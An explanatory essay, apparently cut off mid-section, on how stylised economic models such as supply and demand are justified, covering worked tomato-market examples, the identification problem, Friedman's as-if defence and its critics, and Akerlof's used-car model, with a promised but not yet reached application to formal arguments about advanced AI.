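# How Simple Economic Models Are Justified, and What That Implies for Formal Arguments about Advanced AI

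## What a stylised model is: supply and demand as the example

A stylised model is a simplified description, usually mathematical, that deliberately keeps a few features of a situation and drops or distorts the rest. Economists use such models all the time. The best known is supply and demand, in which the price of a good settles where buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. The diagram of two crossing curves is usually named after the English economist Alfred Marshall, but Antoine-Augustin Cournot had drawn market curves for a particular good by 1838, according to a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (1992).

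Nobody who uses the supply and demand model thinks its assumptions hold exactly. Economists and philosophers of science have long disagreed about why it might be reasonable to rely on it anyway. This disagreement now matters outside economics because several arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on small mathematical models of the same kind, such as models of an agent pursuing a goal or of an economy in which machines do the research.

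### One market, worked in full

Take a town's daily market in tomatoes. Let P be the price of a crate in dollars and Q the number of crates. Buyers want Q = 100 − 2P, so they would take 100 crates if tomatoes were free, and two fewer for each dollar added to the price. Sellers offer Q = 3P. The two amounts are equal when 100 − 2P = 3P, which gives a price of $20 and a quantity of 60 crates.

This is the market's equilibrium, a state that nobody in the model has reason to change. At $25, buyers want 50 crates and sellers bring 75, so a seller with unsold tomatoes does better by cutting the price. At $15, buyers want 70 crates but sellers bring only 45, so some of the buyers who miss out will offer more. *Competitive equilibrium and price-taking*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, uses the same reasoning to find an equilibrium price of $8 in a market for second-hand books. The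 algebra gives only the equilibrium, not how traders reach it or whether they do. CORE Econ's counterexample is an out-of-print biology text, *The Making of a Fly*. Automatic pricing programs drove its price on Amazon above $23 million before it fell back to $106.23.

Suppose the town now charges sellers $5 per crate. A seller who takes P from the buyer keeps P − 5, so supply becomes Q = 3(P − 5). Setting this equal to demand gives 100 − 2P = 3P − 15, so the new price is $23. Sellers keep $18 and the quantity falls to 54. Buyers therefore bear $3 of the $5 and sellers bear $2, even though the sellers pay the town. If the town charged buyers instead, they would pay sellers $18 and the town $5, so each side would bear the same share.

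The split depends on how strongly each side responds to price. If the buyers' price rises by x, they cut their purchases by 2x. Sellers lose 5 − x on each crate and cut their offers by 3(5 − x). The two cuts must be equal, so x = 3, and the buyers' share is 3/(3 + 2), the supply slope divided by the sum of the two slopes. The side that responds less to price therefore pays more. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), an editorial in honour of the economist, derives the same ratio for an import tariff, with percentage responses in place of slopes.

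In the model, buyers bear most of the tax even though the law imposes it on sellers. Most people would not guess this result, yet two straight lines are enough to derive it.

### What the model assumes

An idealisation is an assumption that its user knows to be false and makes in order to simplify. The model of the tomato market needs at least four. The first is that there are many traders, each too small to move the price (economists call them price-takers). The second is that every crate sells at the same price. The third is that everybody knows what everybody else is charging. The fourth is that nothing else changes when the tax is introduced, including incomes, the weather and the price of peppers.

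The textbook chapter *Perfect Competition* says that no market fully meets conditions like these, but some come much closer than others. CORE Econ's *Supply, demand, and competitive equilibrium* lists wheat, rice, coffee and tomatoes among the goods whose traders have very little power over the price. Oil is different because a group of large producers formed a cartel. Even when buyers can easily compare prices, the same good can sell at different prices. In May 2022, British online retailers were charging between £20.59 and £37.20 for the board game Monopoly, which has only one maker.

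The assumption that everyone has full information is also unrealistic. Dealers at New York's Fulton Fish Market display no prices, so a customer has to ask. The economist Kathryn Graddy collected details of 3,357 sales of whiting by one dealer there and found that Asian buyers paid about 7% less per pound than white buyers on average, with no apparent difference between the transactions to explain the gap. The assumption that nothing else changes is never true of any market, but it serves less to describe the tomato market than to narrow the question to what the tax does by itself.

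The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes "Aristotelian" idealisation, which strips away properties that seem irrelevant, from "Galilean" idealisation, which deliberately distorts, as when a physicist treats ice as frictionless. Leaving out the colour of the crates is Aristotelian, and on some accounts involves no falsehood. Assuming that every buyer knows every price is Galilean. Modellers hope to remove Galilean distortions later, for example by putting the friction back. Some philosophers argue that certain distortions can't be removed without dismantling the whole model, and price-taking looks like one of these. The supply curve depends on it, because a seller who can choose her own price has no fixed schedule of amounts she would offer at each going price.

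CORE Econ nevertheless applies the model to the oil market of the 1970s, reasoning that the price was still where demand met the restricted supply. This seems reasonable, but the analyst has to take the cartel's restriction as given, so the model explains the price that followed from the restriction but not the restriction's size.

### What the model rules out

A model with false assumptions may still be informative if it excludes something that could have happened. Suppose a drought removes 15 crates from supply at every price and leaves demand alone. Supply is then Q = 3P − 15, the same equation as under the tax, and the market moves to $23 and 54 crates. A worse drought would move it further along the same demand line. If only supply shifts, price and quantity must go in opposite directions. A season in which supply alone shifted and both of them rose would contradict the model outright.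 (If only demand shifts, they must go the same way.)

A problem arises when both curves may shift, because an analyst who chooses the shifts after the event can fit any outcome. Let demand be Q = 100 + d − 2P and supply be Q = 3P + s, where d and s are the shifts. Suppose the market sold 70 crates at $30 each one day. Then d = 30 and s = −20 reproduce those figures exactly. In general, setting d = Q + 2P − 100 and s = Q − 3P reproduces any price and quantity.

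The same problem applies to the slopes, where it matters more in practice. The demand curve Q = 300 − 12P also passes through the original point of $20 and 60 crates. With that curve, the $5 tax raises the buyers' price by only $1, to $21, and cuts sales to 48 crates. Longer records do not help as long as both curves can shift freely, because any pair of slopes can match every day on record, given the right series of shifts. Economists call this the identification problem. Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, distinguished it from the statistical task of inferring a probability distribution from a sample. Identification is the further step of getting from that distribution to the equations describing behaviour, and a bigger sample does not help with that step.

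Economists learned this from a mistake by Henry Moore, who in 1914 published what he called a law of demand for pig iron, in which the price rose as the quantity rose. In a review of the book a year later, Philip Wright pointed out that business conditions shift the demand for pig iron, so Moore had probably traced a supply curve. Wright added that manufacturers who trusted the law and multiplied their output in the hope of higher prices would be disappointed.

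*Who Invented IV Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) recounts that Wright's explanation took less than a page and that most readers overlooked it. A French author, Marcel Lenoir, had apparently described the problem in 1913. The influential statement came from Elmer Working's *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (1927). Working argued that a line fitted to prices and quantities resembles a demand curve or a supply curve depending on which curve shifts more, and that its slope may not be the true demand slope.

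Wright published a solution in 1928, in an appendix to a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. The economist finds an outside factor that shifts one curve but not the other. Suppose rainfall affects how many tomatoes growers bring but not how many people want. If prices are $3 higher on dry days than on wet days on average, and sales are 6 crates lower, then the demand slope is −6/3, or −2. The method works even if demand also shifts, provided that those shifts are unrelated to the rain. This condition is the method's weak point, because the economist can't get it from the price records and has to argue for it from knowledge of the trade. Stock and Trebbi infer that, for butter and flaxseed, Wright used yield per acre as the factor that shifts supply and the price of a substitute as the factor that shifts demand.

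### Fitting, predicting and explaining

Moore's curve fitted his data, but acting on it would have been disastrous. A model can fit its data well without producing sound forecasts, and people tend to say a model "works" when they mean either one.

Fitting a model means choosing its adjustable numbers so that it reproduces known facts. A novel prediction is a result that the model implies but that nobody used to build or fit it. An economist who estimates the slopes from rainy and dry days, then predicts $23 and 54 crates before the town levies its first tax, has made a novel prediction. Novel predictions can also concern the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes use-novelty, on which evidence counts as novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if people already knew about the evidence. Records of a tax from thirty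 years ago would count if the economist had left them out of the estimation.

Philosophers disagree about whether a prediction's novelty matters in itself. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that prediction has no special value, because a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds, and those grounds are what support it. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that prediction does matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's hundredth prediction more, and Maher argues that this is because the 99 successes are evidence of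 a reliable method.

Fitting a model to data can still be useful. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. After many draws, we estimate that the proportion is close to the observed frequency, and the same draws support that estimate well. But in this case we already have good reason to trust the model of the draws, and only one number is missing. Estimating the slope of tomato demand is similar if we have some independent support for assuming straight lines and price-taking. If we have none, a good fit gives us little reason to accept those assumptions, because a bad model with enough freedom would also have fitted, as the shifting curves showed.

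An explanation gives the reason something happened, and usually also what would have happened otherwise. The rule that tomorrow's price will equal today's may forecast tomato prices quite well on most days, but it doesn't explain them. In the two-line model, the $3 rise results from how buyers and sellers respond, and the model can also be used to calculate the effect of a $10 tax ($26 and 48 crates). People dispute whether this is a real explanation when the assumptions are false. Friedrich Hayek complained in 1946, in a passage that CORE Econ quotes, that the theory of competitive equilibrium "assumes the situation to exist which a true explanation ought to account for". Real competitors undercut one another, advertise and improve their goods, and the model includes none of this.

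A model's explanatory reach is the range of different phenomena it accounts for with the same assumptions and no new adjustable parts. The tomato model has some reach, since the two lines used to work out how the tax is divided also imply that a drought raises the price, and that a legal maximum of $15 leaves buyers wanting 70 crates when sellers bring only 45, which leads to queues or empty stalls. The condition about adjustable parts matters because a theory can easily cover many cases if it can be changed to fit each one. Karl Popper held that Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could explain any conceivable event in their domains, because their explanations could always be adjusted afterwards to suit the facts. Supply and demand has the same fault when an analyst moves both curves at will. Even when used carefully, it has less reach across goods than it appears to. CORE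 Econ applies the model to quinoa and to cotton in the American Civil War, but each market needs its own slopes, and mainly the directions of change carry over from one to the next.

A model that everyone knows to be false might still be worth relying on for two reasons. The first, which economists associate with Milton Friedman, is that false assumptions do no harm if the predictions are good enough, since people may behave as if the assumptions were true. The second is that a false model can still explain what happens if it gets the few important causes or relationships right and distorts only the rest. Sceptics reply that many simple models neither predict well nor explain, even if supply and demand succeeds in real and experimental markets, and that economists' confidence in these models needs some other explanation.

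## The view that a model is judged only by its predictions

In the 1940s several economists attacked the standard theory of the firm by asking businessmen how they made decisions. According to the theory, a firm expands until the last unit it produces adds as much to its costs as to its revenue. Few managers described doing anything like this, and the labour economist Richard Lester thought it would be impractical for the manager of a complicated plant to try. Friedman (1953) replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that the managers' answers had almost no bearing on the theory. His reply is the best-known version of the as-if defence, the claim that a model is acceptable when things behave as if its assumptions were true, even if they are not.

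### The argument of the essay

Friedman starts from the fact that no theory describes its subject completely. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to cover the colour of each trader's eyes, the size of his family and the chemistry of the soil, and it would be useless. Even the critics accept that a theory must leave things out and ask only for "more" realistic assumptions, but they still need a way to decide which details matter. Observing that firms differ in their costs and in their owners' eye colour does not show which of these differences a theory of business can ignore. An economist finds out by checking how much worse the predictions become when she leaves each one out.

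Friedman concludes from this that the realism of assumptions is not a separate test of a theory. He asks instead whether an assumption is a good enough approximation for the purpose at hand, and thinks we can only tell by checking whether the theory's predictions are accurate enough for that purpose, or better than a rival theory's. In his view, critics who point to a false assumption without offering a theory that predicts better have not made a relevant objection.

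He then limits the predictions that count to those about the class of phenomena the hypothesis is designed to explain. The theory of the firm is meant to predict prices and quantities in markets, so what managers say about their own reasoning does not test it. Friedman compares Lester's method to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. The essay's argument depends mostly on this restriction. Without it, the interviews would count as a failed prediction, since the theory taken literally implies that managers weigh marginal costs and revenues. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, points out that ordinary instrumentalists, who value theories purely as tools for prediction, care about all of a theory's observable predictions and would not accept the restriction.

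The test is also specific to each problem. Friedman expected economists to be able to predict the effect of a higher cigarette tax on retail prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors selling an identical product. The same assumption fails for wartime price control. Costs rose during the Second World War while the legal price did not change, so perfect competitors would have cut their output. The manufacturers produced substantially more, which Friedman attributed to each firm's wish to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand.

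He adds that economists would "doubtless" have recognised this failure before the event. If so, they could hardly have done so by comparing predictions with outcomes, because there were no outcomes yet. They would have had to examine the assumptions, using some knowledge of brands and of what the firms wanted.

### The falling body, the leaves and the billiard player

Friedman supports his argument with three examples. The first is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt², where t is the time in seconds and g is about 32 feet per second per second. According to the formula, a compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof should land after two seconds, and it very nearly does, even though it falls through air. The formula is badly wrong for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the thinner air there is closer to a vacuum.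 The ball should take 25 seconds to fall the first 10,000 feet and then be moving at 800 feet per second, but a real ball stops accelerating well before that.

The example shows that whether an air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is "close to zero" depends on what is falling, how far it falls and how much error is tolerable. Measuring actual drops is one way to find out whether the simple formula is accurate enough. Physicists can also work out in advance where it will fail, because they have a more general theory of air resistance, as Friedman acknowledges. Economists seldom have a comparable theory for perfect competition.

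Mäki raises a further difficulty in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, arguing that Friedman paired the wrong assumptions when he compared firms to falling bodies. Assuming a vacuum sets a disturbing force to zero so that physicists can study gravity alone, whereas assuming that firms maximise profits specifies the supposed main cause of their behaviour. The economic counterpart of the vacuum is the assumption that firms' other motives have no strength. If that is false, profit may still be the main motive, just as gravity still pulls on a feather falling through air. But if firms do not pursue profit at all, the theory is wrong about its central cause.

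The second example is the hypothesis that leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. This correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side (in the northern hemisphere), but less so where something shades that side. Leaves do not think or move about, so a completely false account of a process can correctly predict its result.

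Friedman prefers the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow better where there is sun. He says he prefers it because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic. Yet the two accounts also make different predictions about leaf density. If a neighbour builds a wall that shades the south side in July, leaves that could move instantly would do so that day, while a real tree would take at least a season to adjust. The false assumption is therefore misleading when a tree's surroundings have just changed, though it is harmless once the tree has had time to grow.

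Friedman's example of the billiard player is closer to economics. An observer might predict an expert's shots accurately by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly and calculates very quickly, although he does none of this. Friedman trusts the hypothesis because a player who could not get nearly the same results would not be an expert. The example shows that practice can replace calculation. But the argument depends on the player having been selected for his skill, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a novice. The expert might also do worse on a slightly sloping table. Someone who used the equations could include the slope in them, whereas the expert would probably need some practice.

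Friedman applies the same reasoning to firms. A business may come close to maximising its returns through habit, luck or planning, but one that does not will lose resources and eventually close, so the survivors will look like maximisers. This is a serious argument, but it is about a mechanism, selection, and its truth depends on facts about competition, bankruptcy and how quickly conditions change. Mäki cites Koopmans, who insisted in 1957 that if selection is the reason for trusting the theory, economists should study selection itself. Herbert Simon, who worked on how people make decisions in organisations, added in 1963 that nobody had observed whether firms were at their profit-maximising positions. Working out the best position would be as hard for an outsider as it is for the firm.

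Friedman considered the countless applications in which the theory had not been contradicted to be more important evidence. He conceded that this evidence was scattered through memoranda and articles and was very hard to document. Critics doubted this record of success, so his case would be much stronger if somebody had compiled the evidence.

### Why a significant theory would have unrealistic assumptions

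The most quoted sentence in the essay includes the claim that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Taken literally, this is absurd. Mäki observes that a physicist could make the theory of falling bodies more unrealistic by assuming infinite air pressure, and an economist could assume that firms try to maximise their losses, but neither change would improve the theory.

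Friedman made the more modest claim that a hypothesis is important if it explains much by little, which requires picking out a few crucial factors from a mass of circumstances and predicting well from them alone. On this view, a hypothesis that leaves out more and still predicts well is more important, even though it is further from a full description. He adds in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics"* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2021) uses this footnote to answer Mäki's examples.

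Hoyningen-Huene traces the idea to the German sociologist Max Weber, whose "ideal types" are deliberately one-sided concepts, such as a perfectly free market, that researchers use to analyse mixed real cases. Friedman reportedly attended the economist Frank Knight's seminar on Weber in Chicago in the mid-1930s. On this reading, which fits the cigarette example well, perfect competition and monopoly are two pure types, and the economist must judge which of them a particular industry resembles for a particular problem.

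Even on the generous reading, the word "unrealistic" combines three meanings that the philosopher Ernest Nagel separated in 1963. A statement may be unrealistic because it leaves things out, because the evidence suggests that it is false, or because it describes a pure case that never occurs exactly, like a frictionless surface. Every theory is unrealistic in the first way, and good theories in physics are often unrealistic in the third. Neither fact excuses an assumption that is simply false about the things it is supposed to describe. Friedman's example of a wheat-market theory that includes everybody's eye colour shows that economists must leave things out, but it doesn't justify false claims about what they include.

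A defender of Friedman can correctly reply that such falsehoods are also harmless when they are small enough for the purpose, but someone then has to show that they are that small.

### Tools or descriptions

Most readers have taken Friedman for an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories only as tools for prediction and does not ask whether they are true. A realist, by contrast, holds that a successful theory is at least roughly true of the things it describes. Friedman's text supports both readings. He writes that the goal of a science is to predict phenomena not yet observed, which sounds instrumentalist. But he also writes that science looks for "a more fundamental and relatively simple structure" beneath varied appearances, which an instrumentalist would have no reason to say. His scare quotes make his position even harder to interpret. Hoyningen-Huene counts 173 pairs of them in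 41 pages, and "assumptions" is inside them about half the time.

Mäki offers a realist reading, which he admits is partly a rewriting. It relies on an ambiguity in the phrase "as if". An economist may say that prices behave as if competition were the only force at work, in which case competition is real and the only fiction is that it acts alone. An economist may also say that leaves behave as if they were calculating, when no calculation takes place. Mäki keeps the first usage and sets aside the leaf example.

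Hoyningen-Huene keeps both and thinks that "instrumentalist or realist?" is the wrong question. He calls the first kind of falsehood idealisation. It starts from a real factor, and the modeller can correct it gradually, as with the Galilean distortions described earlier. He calls the second kind substitution, because the modeller replaces a real factor with a different one that has roughly the same effect. The leaves, the billiard player and the calculating firm are all substitutions. Physicists have also used substitution, treating the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid although it consists of separate particles. They can use this model and still believe that physics describes reality.

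This seems the most useful result of the dispute, whatever Friedman believed. When a model substitutes an imaginary process for the real one, its predictions are reliable only while both processes would produce the same results. A firm that copies its competitors may price like a profit-maximiser for years, then respond quite differently from one to a tax that none of them has faced. Friedman uses "as if" for both cases, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether a model carries this risk.

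### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson named Friedman's position the "F-twist" and attacked its logic in 1963. He argued that a theory is equivalent to the complete set of its consequences, which includes its assumptions. On this view, a false assumption is itself a false consequence, and that is a defect even if the theory's other consequences are correct.

In the tomato market described earlier, the model implies that a $5 tax raises the buyers' price by $3 and that all buyers pay the same price for the same crate. If the first claim turns out to be right and the second wrong, Samuelson would keep the first, drop the second, and not treat the first's success as support for the whole theory. The correct $3 prediction is not evidence that all buyers pay the same price, nor does it support other results that depend on a single price.

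Friedman has a good answer to part of this. Someone who keeps only the confirmed results has a list, and a list that covers only a $5 tax gives no answer for a $10 tax. Friedman had said that the assumption that leaves seek sunlight is a compact summary of an indefinitely long list of rules about where leaves will be dense. Without the assumption, we would lose the means of generating new predictions. But this does not answer Samuelson's main point. Nobody has checked the new predictions, and a theory with some false consequences may well get them wrong.

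### Looking under the hood

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, made this point in 1992 by comparing a hypothesis to a used car. In his reconstruction, Friedman starts from the premise that a good hypothesis correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain. Friedman then infers that the only test of a hypothesis is whether it predicts those phenomena correctly, and therefore that anything else about it, including the truth of its assumptions, is irrelevant. Similarly, a good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but it does not follow that a test drive is the only test or that a mechanic who opens the hood learns nothing of interest.

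The mistake is in the second step. A buyer would not need the mechanic if she could observe everything the car would ever do, but a test drive shows only a small sample of that, and the condition of the engine is evidence about the rest. A model's record is also only a small sample of its performance. Hausman thinks evidence about the engine matters most when the car has broken down or the owner wants to use it in new conditions, and less when it has run without trouble for years on the same roads.

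Friedman's defenders can fairly say that many false assumptions don't matter, just as a broken air conditioner is no problem in Alaska, to use Hausman's own example. A critic who shows only that an assumption is false hasn't shown that it matters. Friedman also conceded more than his slogans suggest. He allowed that interviews could help economists revise a theory whose predictions had failed, and that people sometimes have to judge a theory before any decisive test is possible. According to Picchio, the section with this more moderate position was new in a later draft, and the historian J. Daniel Hammond attributes the change to criticism from the economists Arthur Burns and George Stigler. Given these concessions, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the truth of a theory's assumptions when judging it.

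Friedman gave a good deal of weight to the realism of assumptions when he criticised other people's models. In 1947 he reviewed *The Economics of Control* by Abba Lerner, who wanted the managers of publicly owned firms to follow a simple rule, roughly to expand output as long as the price covers the cost of one more unit. Friedman objected that Lerner had worked out the formal conditions for an ideal use of resources but largely neglected the institutions needed to achieve it. He asked how the managers would know their costs and what would make them follow the rule. This is a complaint about unrealistic assumptions, and Friedman reprinted the review in the same book as his essay on method.

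He could reply that Lerner's scheme had no record of predictions to examine, so there was nothing else to judge it by. He could also say he was making a rival prediction, that such managers would not behave as Lerner supposed. Both replies are reasonable, but either one would amount to admitting that when a model is applied to untried arrangements, the realism of its assumptions is a large part of the available evidence.

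A more famous case is the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. It held up well in the 1950s and 1960s, and on the usual account, parts of which the historian James Forder disputes, policymakers thought they could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Friedman argued that this tradeoff was temporary. When a government expands the money supply, prices rise before wages do, so employers find labour cheaper and hire more. Workers accept the jobs because they still judge their wages by the old prices. Eventually they notice that their pay buys less and demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its former level with inflation higher than before.

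Picchio argues that a defender of the Phillips curve could have used Friedman's 1953 essay against him. The curve had predicted well what it was meant to predict, and it was no more meant to predict workers' beliefs about prices than the theory Lester criticized was meant to predict what managers told him about costs. Friedman considered those beliefs anyway, and he turned out to be right. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the recession of 1973–75, and the economists Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis rank his forecast among the greatest successes in macroeconomic forecasting.

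One can describe this episode as a victory for the 1953 method, since Friedman proposed a rival hypothesis and its predictions proved more accurate. His essay allowed economists to use psychology to construct hypotheses, though not to test them. That defence works well in hindsight, from 1975. In 1968, however, the main reason to distrust the curve was that it depended on workers failing to notice rising prices, and a government that waited for the decisive test would have had to live through that test. Robert Lucas later extended the warning to other relationships that may break down when policy changes.

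### Three kinds of assumption

If some false assumptions matter and others don't, an economist needs a way to tell them apart. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, argues that Friedman went wrong by treating all assumptions alike. Musgrave distinguishes negligibility assumptions, on which some factor has hardly any effect on the result, from domain assumptions, which specify where the theory applies, and heuristic assumptions, which simplify the theory to make it easier to develop. Nurmi, in *F-Twist, Rationality and Political Institutions*, reports that Nagel and Tietzel also found Friedman's claim too sweeping because it ignores such differences.

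The same sentence can serve as any of the three kinds of assumption, so we have to ask what an economist means by it. Mäki recommends restating the assumption as the claim its user intends. For example, "there is no air" is false on any rooftop, but the intended claim may be that the air makes no difference worth worrying about to this ball, which may be true and should be. The idealisations of the tomato market can also be restated this way, and each then needs a different check.

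The assumption that all crates sell at one price would be false if half the buyers paid a dollar above the average and half paid a dollar below. But if both halves had the same straight-line demand, the extra purchases by the second group would exactly offset the missing purchases by the first. The tax would still raise the average price by $3, so the assumption's error would be negligible for this purpose.

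The assumption that buyers have full information is more doubtful. Suppose that half the buyers never learn the going price and together always buy their usual 30 crates. Demand is then Q = 80 − P, which still gives a price of $20 and sales of 60 crates before the tax. After the tax, the price is $23.75 and sales are 56.25 crates, whereas the original model predicts $23 and 54 crates. A town treasurer estimating receipts may be happy to ignore the model's error, which is about 4%. The error matters more to a councillor who wants to know who bears the tax, because the buyers' share is 75% rather than 60%. Finding that some buyers are ignorant is therefore not enough to tell whether their ignorance is negligible. One also has to estimate the size of its effect and compare it with the error that the user can tolerate.

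Price-taking works better as a domain assumption. The economist uses the two lines only where no trader can move the price, and checks this by looking at the market before predicting anything. If one company bought all the farms and costs stayed the same, it would maximize its profit by selling 37.5 crates at $31.25 each. The $5 tax would then raise its price by about $1.88, not $3. That outcome would not refute the competitive model, because the model was not meant for such a market.

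For assumptions of this kind, Friedman's slogan is backwards. The more unrealistic they are, the fewer markets the theory covers, and if no market satisfies them, it covers none. The analyst also has to state the theory's limits beforehand, because declaring a market outside its domain only after a prediction has failed has the same fault as shifting both curves after the event. Friedman accepted that a hypothesis includes a statement of where it works, though he expected people to revise that statement with experience.

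The assumption that nothing else changes can be heuristic. An economist might hold the price of peppers fixed while she works out the basic effect of the tax, and plan to let it vary later. Suppose that each extra dollar on the price of tomatoes raises the price of peppers by 50 cents, because some buyers switch, and that each extra dollar on the price of peppers raises demand for tomatoes by one crate. The demand line becomes Q = 90 − 1.5P, and the tax now raises the price to $23.33, with sales of 55 crates. She can check the heuristic assumption by carrying out this later step and seeing whether her conclusion still holds. Here it does, since buyers still bear most of the tax. If she never takes the step, or the mathematics makes it impossible, she is in effect claiming that the omitted factor is negligible, and she needs evidence for that claim.

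## The view that a false model can still explain

Friedman asked only that a model predict well. Many economists also want it to explain why something happened, and they believe that a model they know to be false can do so. The philosopher Julian Reiss presents this as a paradox, because people normally expect an explanation to be true. One answer is that a model can be right about a single cause even if it is wrong about everything else. Another is that a model is an imaginary case, which economists compare with real ones much as a doctor compares a patient with earlier patients.

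### Shielding one cause from the others

A chemist can purify a substance before testing what it does, but economists can seldom do anything similar. Fontaine and Leonard, in *The Experiment in the History of Economics*, quote a 1985 textbook by Samuelson and William Nordhaus that compares economists to astronomers and meteorologists, who mostly have to observe. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, argues that a modeller's assumptions isolate a factor much as purification isolates a substance. An astronomer can study the pull between the sun and one planet by assuming that the other planets exert no pull. An economist can study international trade by assuming that there are only two countries and that each makes one good.

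On this account, even strange assumptions may have a sensible purpose. Mäki reads the assumption of perfect information, which seems to add superhuman minds to the market, as a way of leaving out the search for prices so that the economist can study what is left.

John Stuart Mill gave the idea its classic form in 1836. He thought political economy works out what people would do if they pursued wealth and hardly anything else. Its laws therefore describe tendencies, which continue to operate even when other causes hide their usual effect. In the tomato market, a $5 tax raises the buyers' price from $20 to $23. If the town also caps the price at $20, sellers keep only $15 after the tax and bring 45 crates, while buyers still want 60. The tax then causes a shortage of 15 crates instead of a higher price, so someone who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that the tax had done nothing.

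The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses "capacity" for a cause's power to make the same contribution in different settings. If a cause has a capacity, economists can study it alone and then work out its effect alongside other causes. The tax and the drought described earlier each add $3 to the price of tomatoes, and together they add $6. But simple addition works here only because the supply and demand lines are straight and nobody caps the price. Mechanics has a general rule for combining forces, whereas economists need different rules in different models. Cartwright (2010), in *Models*, adds that it takes a great deal of varied, independent evidence to establish that a factor has a capacity at all. The model can't supply that evidence, because the modeller built the factor's contribution into it.

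In *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models*, Till Grüne-Yanoff rejects the comparison between models and experiments. An experimenter starts with a concrete setting and controls it, whereas a modeller usually invents a setting and looks for real counterparts afterwards. Mäki can reply that this doesn't matter as long as the finished model contains one cause shielded from the rest. Grüne-Yanoff's other objection, that modellers often idealise the cause they want to study, is harder to answer. For example, they describe a firm with no clear plan as one that calculates its best output, which replaces the cause with a simpler one instead of isolating it.

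### Akerlof's used cars

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* begins with the question of why a new car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom. His model isolates one possible cause, that sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Suppose car quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, in thousands of dollars. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q. Every car of quality above zero is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so the owners would sell if buyers could see the quality.

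Suppose instead that buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car has the same price p. Owners will offer a car for sale only if it is worth p or less to them. For any price up to 2, the average quality of the cars on offer is then p/2. The average car on offer is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay p.

If every owner offered their car for sale, the average car would be worth $1,500 to a buyer. At that price, the owners of the best quarter keep theirs, and the remaining cars are worth only $1,125 on average. At $1,125, more owners drop out, and the cars still on offer are worth about $844 on average. At every positive price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers on average than the price, so nothing sells, even though nearly every sale would have benefited both sides.

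Each owner who keeps a good car lowers the average quality of the cars for sale. Buyers will then pay less, so the owner of the next best car withdraws too. Someone who accepts Mäki's account would hope to find this mechanism in real markets, even though real used cars do sell. Real markets also have guarantees, inspections and dealers with reputations, and Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names as ways to counteract the problem. A defender can say that the model leaves these out just as the formula for falling bodies leaves out air resistance.

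### Results that depend on the added structure

Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, recalls that she long defended economists against the complaint that their assumptions are unrealistic. She objects to everything a modeller has to add, not to the removal of other causes. In physics, the result of a thought experiment follows largely from a few well-tested principles. Economics has few principles, and little of interest follows from the idea that people choose what they prefer until the modeller also specifies how many people there are, how long they live, exactly what they like and who moves first.

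Cartwright argues in *The Limits of Exact Science, from Economics to Physics* that we can expect exact results only where our models fit. One of her examples is a model of unemployment that Christopher Pissarides published in 1992. In the model, workers who lose their jobs also lose skills, so firms expect weaker applicants and open fewer jobs, and a brief slump can have lasting effects. This is a plausible story about one cause. But to derive the result, Pissarides assumes an economy unlike any real one, in which workers live for exactly two periods, every job lasts one period and a particular bargaining formula sets wages.

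Akerlof's market has the same weakness. If quality runs evenly from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, and buyers still can't observe it, then at a price of 2 every owner is willing to sell. The average quality is 1.5, and the average car is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so all the cars sell. The collapse therefore depends on some cars being nearly worthless, as well as on quality being hidden. It also depends on buyers valuing a car at less than twice what its owner does. If buyers valued a car of quality q at 2.2q, the average car offered at price p in the original market would be worth 1.1p to them, and they would buy.

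Cartwright's objection is therefore correct about the total collapse of the market. The isolated cause doesn't produce a total collapse by itself, so an economist who expected one wherever sellers know more than buyers would often be wrong.

### Robustness analysis as a reply

The natural response is robustness analysis, which means checking whether a model's result still holds when other idealisations replace the original ones. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

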